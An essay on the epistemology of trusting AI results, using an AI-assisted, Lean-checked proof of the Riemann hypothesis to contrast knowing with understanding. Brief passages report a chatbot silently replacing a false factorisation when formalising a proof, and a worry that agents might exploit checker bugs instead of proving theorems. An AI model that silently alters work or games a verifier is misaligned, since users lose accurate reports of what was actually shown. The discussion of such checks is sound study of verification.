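# Knowing That an AI Is Right and Understanding Why: What Responsible Reliance and Accountability Require

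## What separates knowing that from understanding why?

Philosophers who study knowledge distinguish knowing that something is true from understanding why it is true. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm illustrates the difference with a person who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 instead of adding the numbers herself. She knows a necessary truth, one that could not have been otherwise, but she does not see why it could not. If a friend tells her that the sum is *necessarily* 293, she can accept that on the friend's word and still not see why. Someone who works out the sum (200 + 80 = 280, 7 + 6 = 13, so the total is 293) does see why. He can also say at once how the total would change if the 86 became 87, and why.

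The gap between knowing that a sum is right and understanding why hardly matters, because anyone can work the sum out by hand. It matters more now that AI systems reach conclusions that people can confirm but cannot explain. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies as correct a proof of 17 million lines of code, made with the AI model Claude. Mathematicians can barely read the proof, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

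Philosophers have only recently had much to say about such cases, although the topic is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the Greek word *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, may be closer to "understanding" than to "knowledge", since Aristotle thought that having it required grasping a thing's cause. Modern epistemologists instead studied what makes a belief in a single statement knowledge. Three philosophers did most to revive interest in understanding around the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that the great achievements of science and art often aim at understanding, and that a theory of knowledge alone cannot make sense of them. Linda Zagzebski, who studies the intellectual virtues, thought it one-sided to focus on knowledge and neglect other goods of the mind, such as understanding and wisdom. Jonathan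 Kvanvig went further and argued that understanding is worth more than any of its ingredients, such as truth or justification, while knowledge is not.

### Justified belief and knowledge

A justified belief is one held on good grounds, whether or not it is true. A forecaster who reads her instruments carefully and expects rain has a justified belief even if the day stays dry. In that case she did not know it would rain, because nobody can know what is false. Philosophers call a state *factive* when a person can be in it only if its content is true, and nearly all of them agree that knowledge is factive.

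The traditional analysis sets three conditions for knowing that a statement is true: the statement is true, the person believes it, and her belief is justified. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would.

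Philosophers disagree about what makes grounds for a belief good. Internalists consider only what is in the believer's mind, such as her evidence. Externalists also consider facts outside it, especially whether her way of forming beliefs usually leads to true ones. Believing a pocket calculator's answer meets both standards, because the calculator is reliable and its user has years of correct answers as evidence that it is. Believing an unfamiliar AI system's answer can meet the externalist standard but not the internalist one, if the system is highly reliable and its user has no evidence of that.

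A justified true belief is not always knowledge, as Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because it is true only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, and no revision of the definition to exclude such cases has won wide acceptance. A doctor would be in the same position if she trusted a diagnostic program with an excellent record on a day when two of its errors cancelled out. Her trust would be reasonable and the diagnosis right, but she would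 not know it was right, because the errors cancelled by luck.

### From knowing why to understanding why

Someone can know that a statement is true without having any idea why. Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, uses one example to distinguish knowing that, knowing why and understanding why. A reliable climate scientist tells a listener that the earth's average temperature has risen since the middle of the twentieth century, and the listener now knows that it has. The scientist adds that it has risen mainly because of greenhouse gases. The listener now *knows why*, because he knows a true statement of the form "p because q". But if he has no notion of how more of these gases could make the planet warmer, then in Baumberger's view he does not yet *understand why*. For that he would have to grasp how p depends on q.

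"Grasp" is a metaphor, and much of the philosophical work on understanding has tried to replace it with something plainer. Baumberger, adapting a proposal by Alison Hills, replaces it with abilities. A person who understands why the temperature has risen can explain how it depends on the gases, reason from the gases to the warming, and handle similar cases, such as what would have happened if the concentrations had risen half as much. Elgin likewise treats knowing how to use what one has understood as an important part of grasping, and *Understanding* (2026), a paper on the assurance of automated systems, adopts this point from her. Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities go beyond knowledge or are only more knowledge, but on either view the listener who can only repeat the scientist's sentence lacks them.

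Understanding a whole subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, is broader than understanding why one thing is true. A person who has it grasps how the parts of a topic, such as global warming or the American presidency, fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* mentions a student who memorises facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. A mathematician could also see why one theorem holds but have a poor sense of the field around it.

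Like knowledge, understanding why appears to be factive, meaning that a false explanation cannot provide it. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring. An owner who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned, however coherent the arson story is. It is less clear whether understanding a whole subject is factive, since people seem to understand a good deal through theories that are not strictly true.

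### The feeling of understanding

The owner with the arson story may well feel that he or she understands the fire. Because people can have this feeling about a wrong explanation, many philosophers of science distrusted the notion of understanding. Carl Hempel, the most influential of them, worried that an answer can remove a person's puzzlement and still be worthless as science because it cannot be tested objectively. Conspiracy theories give some people a strong sense of understanding that correct explanations can fail to provide. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had already set aside understanding as a feeling of familiarity in 1948. They used the word only for showing that an event is a special case of a general regularity.

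Henk de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. The feeling is not necessary, since a person may come to understand without any "aha". It is not sufficient either, because, as Baumberger points out, someone who cannot say how an outcome depends on its cause does not understand it, however strong his sense of revelation. For de Regt, understanding depends on skill in using theories and models. In *Making sense of understanding* (2004) he defended this view against J. D. Trout, whom he took to dismiss understanding as irrelevant to knowledge and perhaps dangerous. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that de Regt had misread him and that he had distinguished genuine understanding from a counterfeit kind. If so, the two are closer than the exchange suggests, since neither takes the feeling as proof of understanding. They would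 then disagree only over whether a theory of explanation should take into account the skills of the people who use it. De Regt thinks it must, and *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) bases his account on how intelligible a theory is to the scientists who work with it.

There is evidence that the feeling of understanding can mislead. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, when they are badly wrong. Petri Ylikoski sees peer review partly as a defence against such illusions, because it exposes private insights to other people's criticism. Grimm and Peter Lipton both think the "aha" experience has some value as a guide, but it would be rash to rely on it alone when there is a better test. Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, remarked that understanding is no more private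 than knowledge, and that examiners test for both. An examiner who wants to know whether a student understands the bicycle can ask what would happen with a smaller rear sprocket.

### Three things a person may fail to understand

Someone who accepts an AI's conclusion but complains of not understanding it may mean that they don't understand why the conclusion is true, how the argument for it works, or how the AI works internally. People often confuse these kinds of understanding, though a person can have any one without the others.

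Baumberger distinguishes understanding some part of the world from understanding a representation of it. A historian of chemistry can understand the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were once thought to give off, but nobody can use the theory to understand combustion, because it is false. The same gap can exist when an argument is correct. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One proof starts with n = 1, where both sides equal 1. The next step is to show that if the rule holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the rule with n + 1 in place of n. A reader can follow every line, agree that the rule must hold for all n, and still wonder why the total should be half of n(n + 1).

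Now suppose we write the numbers from 1 to n in a row, and underneath write them again in reverse order. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that. Someone who sees this understands why the rule is true. If an AI had produced only the first proof, she would understand why its conclusion holds without having followed its argument. Machine proofs seem especially prone to leave readers knowing that a result is true without understanding why. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) cites Jeremy Avigad, who concedes that some prominent computer-generated proofs do poorly at helping readers understand, though he suggests that formal proofs may offer another kind of understanding.

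A person can know that an AI's answer is right, or understand why it is right, without knowing how the AI works. A driver who reads the fuel gauge knows that the tank is half empty without thinking about how the gauge works. Understanding a machine also doesn't guarantee understanding why what it reports is true. A mechanic who understands the gauge perfectly may have no idea why the tank is half empty. Similarly, a programmer who has written a simple program to search for proofs can understand every instruction in it but be unable to follow the million-line proof it prints or say why the theorem is true.

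Mathematicians who study an AI's results usually want to understand the argument and why its conclusion holds. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes how two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, went through an earlier piece of Claude's mathematics to understand the new results and how they relate to previous work. They could do this without learning what had happened inside the model, which is much harder to understand. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) observes that people can inspect parts of such a machine without knowing what kind of mathematical object the whole has become. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that current AI tools are quite opaque about how they solve problems, and that companies keep the workings of many of them secret. Human authors, by contrast, can tell their colleagues about the false starts and insights behind a proof,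 which helps others absorb it.

A forecasting model may predict a storm's track without giving any argument for it. A meteorologist might still understand from the winds that steer the storm why it will turn north, even if she has no idea how the model arrived at the same track.

### Relying on a conclusion and answering for it

Most people who use such a forecast will not be meteorologists. A harbour master with no training in the subject sees that the model predicts the storm will turn north, towards her port. She knows that the model has been right far more often than not, so she closes the port.

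*Responsible reliance* means acting on a conclusion with grounds good enough for what is at stake. The same grounds may be enough for cancelling a picnic but not for evacuating a city, so the model's record alone cannot show whether she relied on the forecast responsibly. The central question is whether justified belief in a conclusion can ever be enough when the stakes are high, or whether the person acting must also understand something. If she must, she may need to understand why the storm will turn, or perhaps only enough about the model to tell when it is likely to fail.

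To be *accountable* is to be open to demands for a justification, and to blame or a penalty if the justification is poor. *Answerability* is the part of accountability that involves being asked for one's reasons and owing them. Suppose a shipowner who lost a day's trade asks the harbour master why she closed the port. She can describe the model's record but cannot explain why the storm was going to turn. Baumberger notes that a person who knows an explanation only because an expert told her may have no other reason to offer for it, while a person who understands can cite grounds for the explanation itself. The central question about accountability is whether the harbour master owes the shipowner only good grounds for trusting the conclusion, or also the reasons why it was true. She may owe him those reasons, which she cannot give, even if she was right to close the port.

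## How can a conclusion be confirmed when nobody can follow the reasoning?

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann put forward a hypothesis about the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. These numbers have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2, so that they all lie on one line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from the number mathematicians expect.

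On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof he had made with Claude. He published 175,187 files of code and no paper. The code is written for Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that mechanically checks whether every step of a formal proof follows. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, as Landymore reported, he said that this number had been a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Even that would take more than three years to read at a page every ten minutes, eight hours a day, and few people can read number theory that fast.

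Yet the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence that the proof was correct. They could do this so quickly because checking a formal proof doesn't require anyone to follow it.

### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof has a much simpler structure than an article in a mathematics journal. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". To check a line, a program only has to confirm that it is an axiom or find the two earlier lines it follows from. The check doesn't depend on what the lines mean. The proof assistant Lean uses a richer logic than Hilbert's, but the principle is the same.

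Such proofs are so long that people rarely write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Both formal proofs followed arguments that people had already written out. Alpöge's code had no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis to follow, so any reason to believe the hypothesis had to come from the code.

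### The four checks

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to judging such code, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena. He recommends checking four things: that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians have in mind, that Lean can run all the code without errors, that the code really establishes that theorem and not some other, and that it does not take advantage of a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the Riemann proof passed all four checks.

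Only a person can judge whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. To show what can go wrong, Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass the checker.

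The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Counting n from 0 is correct here, since n = 0 gives the trivial zero −2 and n = 1 gives −4. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.

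A reader who knows some mathematics can therefore check this statement in a few minutes, if she trusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The statements of other theorems are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

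Compiling the code means running all of it through Lean to check for errors or gaps, which takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company had lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In the Riemann case, dozens of people compiled the code and all got the same export file, a raw record of the finished proof.

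Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. For example, somewhere in 17 million lines an author could redefine a term so that the final theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but amounts to something trivial. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. Sutherland also listed the axioms on which the proof depends. There were only the three standard ones, so nobody had slipped in the hypothesis, or anything else unproved, as an assumption. The need for such a comparison is quite practical. Buzzard found that of 290 papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, the code for around 38 did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

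The checker itself could still have a bug. Every Lean proof has to pass the *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core that checks the individual steps. In July 2026 someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a programming error. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the proof because of a different bug. Although a second checker can fail too, de Moura, who created Lean, still recommends independent checkers because the false proof had to exploit two distinct bugs to pass both.

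Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with a proof of their own soundness. The main one, described in de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), is con-leche. Its proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. A second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, made to guard against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. On Sutherland's machine, con-leche checked the Riemann proof's nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in a little over three minutes, and nanoda took 28 minutes. Both accepted the proof, as did con-ron, Lean's official kernel and several checkers that outsiders had written in various languages.

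### What still rests on human judgement

These checkers are less independent of each other, and of the proof, than they may seem. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, each ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. So the same family of AI models contributed to the proof, wrote one of its most important checkers and helped run the checks. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people had wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving a theorem. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

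The agreement of so many checkers would be hard to explain if the proof were wrong. People wrote nanoda long before the proof existed, and its users could run it without Claude. An invalid step would have had to get past checkers with different code, on dozens of machines whose owners had no common interest in the outcome. Nobody has suggested a plausible way this could have happened.

People still had to decide that Mathlib's statement expresses what Riemann meant. They also had to accept some assumptions that no checker can remove. Con-leche's soundness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. People also had to trust that the computers worked and that those who reported the results were honest. But mathematicians assume the consistency of set theory in nearly all their work and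 trust each other's reports all the time, so the Riemann hypothesis is no less secure for depending on these assumptions.

People can understand part of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, divides it into three stages. The first establishes an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would violate this bound. The third uses a symmetry that Riemann knew: if s is a non-trivial zero, then so is 1 − s. A non-trivial zero with real part less than 1/2 would therefore have a partner with real part greater than 1/2, which the second stage rules out. Anyone can follow this last step, but almost all the difficulty is in establishing the bound, which people cannot yet follow.

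### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Readers who want to understand a machine-checked theorem turn to a written account of the proof, if there is one. An OpenAI system proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof in a paper, together with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

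Their simplest example of how this can happen uses the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this fact, based on the false claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. They asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, and it returned a proof that compiled, but it had replaced the bad factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. A user who checked only whether the code compiled would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

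The discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes case are subtler. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. The two proofs also rely on different infinite sums. Elsewhere the code contains a different bound from the paper's and a substantially different argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code confirms the theorem but not the paper's argument, so mathematicians should referee the paper like any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

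Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. The result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. But it suggests that no automatic test will ever be able to guarantee, in every case, that the code matches the text.

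If the written Navier–Stokes argument contained a mistake, a careful reader would know that the theorem is true, because Lean has confirmed it, but would be wrong about why. That is arguably worse than having no explanation, since she would have no reason to look for a better one.

As Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge avoided the problem by releasing no written proof. It may return as people write their own accounts. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed the same kinds of check the next day. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems, that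 reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements it does not prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation that leaves the central arithmetic bound underived. Both authors clearly mark what they leave unproved, but readers have to judge the arguments they do give in the ordinary way, because the checkers examined only the Lean code.

### Three kinds of independent check

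An *independent check* is a way of confirming a conclusion without following the reasoning that produced it. One kind is checking a formal proof, which can establish statements about infinitely many cases, but somebody has to produce the proof and somebody has to vet the statement. Outside mathematics and computer programming, few questions come in a form that allows formal proof.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,051 is prime, and it replies that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. A person who tried the prime numbers in order would have to reject 22 of them before reaching 83, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. This check works whether the AI tried the primes one by one, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or guessed.

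The factors also show why 8,051 is not prime, since a number greater than 1 is not prime exactly when it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. So a person can understand why an answer is right without knowing how it was found. Fermat's little theorem provides another test. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but a computer can quickly show that the remainder is different. Someone who relies on this test knows that 8,051 has smaller factors but not what they are.

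The Riemann hypothesis has no easy test of this sort. A single nontrivial zero off the critical line would refute it, and mathematicians could check that zero by direct calculation. But the hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so no list of examples can prove it.

When there is no formal proof or easy test of a conclusion, people can rely on the AI system's track record. If a system's true error rate were at least 1%, its chance of getting 300 independent tests all right would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So when a system makes no errors in 300 such tests, statisticians conclude, at 95% confidence, that its error rate is below about 1%. People rely mainly on track records of this kind when they use AI to forecast hurricanes or read mammograms.

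The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the test cases, and this is often its weak point. If one patient in 500 has a rare condition on which the system always fails, there is about a 55% chance that 300 randomly chosen test patients include nobody with that condition. The system could then have a perfect test record and still fail every patient who has it. It would fail more often at a hospital where the condition is common.

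Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone cannot justify trust in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, which trains large networks on data. In many real settings, rare events happen much more often than simple statistics would suggest. The same training data can also yield several models that do equally well on tests but behave very differently in use. Because the models are opaque, scientists can seldom tell in advance which of them will fail or when. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but only if their justification includes something besides the track record.

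Duede also observes that opacity does not matter where people can verify the output independently. Such verification is the main difference between a track record and the other two kinds of check. A track record is evidence about the source, so people have to infer from it that the source is right this time. Multiplying 83 by 97, or running the Riemann proof through a checker, gives evidence about the answer itself. A proof that passed the checker would confirm the Riemann hypothesis just as well even if Claude were wrong about mathematics nine times out of ten.

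### What kind of knowledge results

Philosophers argued about a similar case nearly half a century ago. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through far more cases than a person could check by hand. Calude (2001) writes in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* that the problem is one of the simplest in mathematics to understand, and that its computer-aided proof forced mathematicians to question what a proof is.

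In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Lecture slides entitled *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his main claims. Philosophers had traditionally considered mathematical knowledge *a priori*, meaning that it rests on reasoning alone. Tymoczko held that mathematicians could know the theorem only *a posteriori*, or from experience, because they had to trust a computer and its program as a physicist trusts her instruments.

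One objection is that people make mistakes too. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for over a decade (Quanta Magazine, 2023). On the day Alpöge released his code, a colleague of Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within about eight hours of its posting. If fallible checking makes knowledge empirical, then perhaps long human proofs never gave a priori knowledge either. Tymoczko could reply that the errors are of different kinds. Kempe's mistake was in his reasoning, so a reader could in principle find it by thinking about maps, but thinking about the mathematics won't reveal a faulty memory chip.

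His claim about the concept of proof looks weaker now than it did in 1979. Appel and Haken combined ordinary argument with the output of a special-purpose program, but others have since checked the whole proof of the four-colour theorem with a proof assistant. The Riemann code comes far closer to Hilbert's definition of a proof than journal articles do; Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has even tried to submit an article in Hilbert's strict form. A proof that people can't understand can still settle whether the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede insist in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must also be intelligible to people, but that is an additional requirement.

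Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the four-colour debate led philosophers to Wittgenstein's distinction between a proof and an experiment, which they think dissolves some of the supposed problems. The distinction helps here. Running Lean on a file is an experiment because the outcome depends on how a physical machine behaves. The experiment tests whether the file contains a proof, and that does not depend on any machine.

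Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind and knowledge, denied that relying on an outside source always makes knowledge empirical. Malmgren explains his reasoning in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*. A mathematician on the last page of a long proof relies on her memory of the first, but that memory only keeps the earlier results available to her and is not part of her evidence for the theorem. Burge thought perception plays a similar role when we learn something by being told it. Hearing the words gives us access to the speaker's belief without adding to its justification. In 1998 he extended this account to computer proofs. He also distinguished justification, for which a person can cite reasons, from *entitlement*. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains, a person can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any reasons for it.

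If Burge is right, a mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis from a computer might know it a priori after all. The comparison with memory is strained, though, and Christensen (1997), who examines it at length, calls it surprising and provocative. Memory preserves a justification that the thinker once had, and a speaker passes on one that she has, but no human being has ever had the full justification for the Riemann hypothesis in mind. A defender of Burge could answer that the code contains it, and that entitlement does not require anyone to have held it. But if asked why she believes the hypothesis, the mathematician would mention the checkers, the machines and the dozens of people who got the same result, all of which is ordinary empirical evidence. If two of the checkers had disagreed, she would rightly have become less confident. Tymoczko therefore seems to have been right that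 the mathematician knows a necessary truth on empirical grounds, much like the person who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293.

An empirical belief can still be knowledge if the grounds for it are good enough. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek explain when they are, in an account they call *computational reliabilism*. They start from process reliabilism, the externalist theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. They focus mainly on computer simulations, which are often too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that scientists can gain knowledge from an opaque simulation if they have reason to think it reliable. Such reasons can come from four sources: tests of whether the program solves its equations properly and fits the world, tests of whether the results hold up when conditions vary, the successes and failures of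 similar programs, and the judgement of experts.

The Riemann proof does well on a similar list. Con-leche comes with a proof of its own soundness. The result held when people changed the checker, the programming language and the machine. Lean has been used for years, with very few serious bugs until 2026. Experts had also vetted the statement.

Critics of reliabilism have long complained that it is unclear which process to assess. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture counts against the process of "believing whatever a Lean kernel accepts". A narrower process, "believing a carefully vetted statement after several up-to-date checkers, some of them verified, have accepted the proof", has no known failures but a much shorter history. The narrower description seems fairer because it includes the precautions that people actually took, with good reason. The complaint has more force for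 an opaque forecasting model, where Duede's doubts apply and nobody can say exactly which features of a new case would make the old record irrelevant.

The precautions also guard against Gettier cases. Suppose the Riemann code had contained an invalid step, one checker had missed it because of a bug, and the hypothesis had been true anyway. Anyone who relied on that checker would have been right only by luck. Running many different checkers makes this kind of luck very unlikely. We can reasonably conclude that the people who ran these checks, and those with good reason to trust their reports, know that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

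## Is understanding why more than knowing the cause?

Someone who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true may still want to know why. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, she lacks only another piece of knowledge. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton, whom Grimm quotes, held that understanding why takes no "superknowledge, but simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". If Lipton is right, an AI system that reports a conclusion and correctly states the reason for it has told its user all she needs to understand why the conclusion is true.

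Most philosophers of science accept some version of this view, but Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, found that nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about understanding rejected it. Duncan Pritchard has since argued against it in three steps, about a child, a lucky homeowner and the nature of achievement.

### Pritchard's case against the traditional view

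Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, gives an example that Grimm retells as follows. A family come home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that faulty wiring caused it. The chief is a reliable source and the boy can follow the words, so he now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and therefore knows why it burned. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard thinks it would be wrong to say that he understands why the house burned. For that he would need a sound "explanatory story" about how the cause and the effect are related.

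Adults can be in the same position. Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, discusses another of Pritchard's examples, in which a scientist, Kate, learns from a specialist that introducing oxygen caused a chemical reaction. Kate is good at chemistry but cannot see why oxygen should have had this effect. Lawler adds that a scientist could also reach this position through her own experiments, which might establish that the oxygen made the difference before she had any idea how. Similarly, a medical researcher might use AI to search patient records for a drug's side effects and then confirm one of them in a trial. She would know why the patients fell ill but not how the drug made them ill.

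Pritchard's next argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates with an archer. A gust of wind blows her arrow off course, a second gust blows it back, and she hits the target. This is *intervening luck*, because it comes between the shot and the hit. The Gettier case of the man with ten coins in his pocket involves the same kind of luck. In a second case, there is no wind, but an invisible force field protects every target on the range except the one she happened to choose. This is *environmental luck*, because she could easily have failed even though nothing interfered with her shot.

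The standard example of environmental luck in forming a belief is a driver who looks at a real barn in a county full of convincing fakes. Many philosophers have held that he does not know he is looking at a barn, because he could so easily have been wrong. Pritchard's example is a homeowner who asks a fire officer why his house is burning and gets the right answer. Unknown to him, most of the people in uniform nearby are on their way to a costume party and would have told him something false. Pritchard thinks that the homeowner does not know why his house burned down but does understand why, since he has all the true beliefs he needs and acquired them in the right way. On Pritchard's view, then, the two kinds of luck have these effects:

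| Kind of luck | Knowing why | Understanding why |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening: luck comes between the belief and the fact | Lost | Lost |
| Environmental: a good source among many bad ones | Lost | Kept |

Pritchard explains the difference by arguing that understanding is an achievement, which he defines as a success due to a person's ability. The hit was not an achievement for the archer whose arrow the wind blew back on course, but it was for the archer who chose the one unprotected target, because her skill took the arrow there. Achievements are compatible with environmental luck, so if understanding is an achievement, it should be too.

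Knowing something often takes less than understanding it. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. The visitor comes to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Someone who understands an explanation has to fit its pieces together herself. Pritchard thinks this makes understanding a *strong* achievement, one that either overcomes a significant obstacle or draws on significant ability, as when Sherlock Holmes reads clues with ease because he is so good at it. Pritchard also holds that achievements are valuable for their own sake, which would explain why people would rather understand something than merely know it.

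### Two ways to know a cause

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm replies that "knowing the cause" can mean two things. A person may only assent, on good grounds, to the statement that p because q. Or she may grasp how the effect depends on the cause, so that she can tell how a change in one would change the other. Grimm compares this to the sum 207 + 86 = 293, which a person can take on trust or see for herself. He grants that assent is not enough for understanding, but he thinks that grasping the dependence is enough, and that it still counts as knowing the cause.

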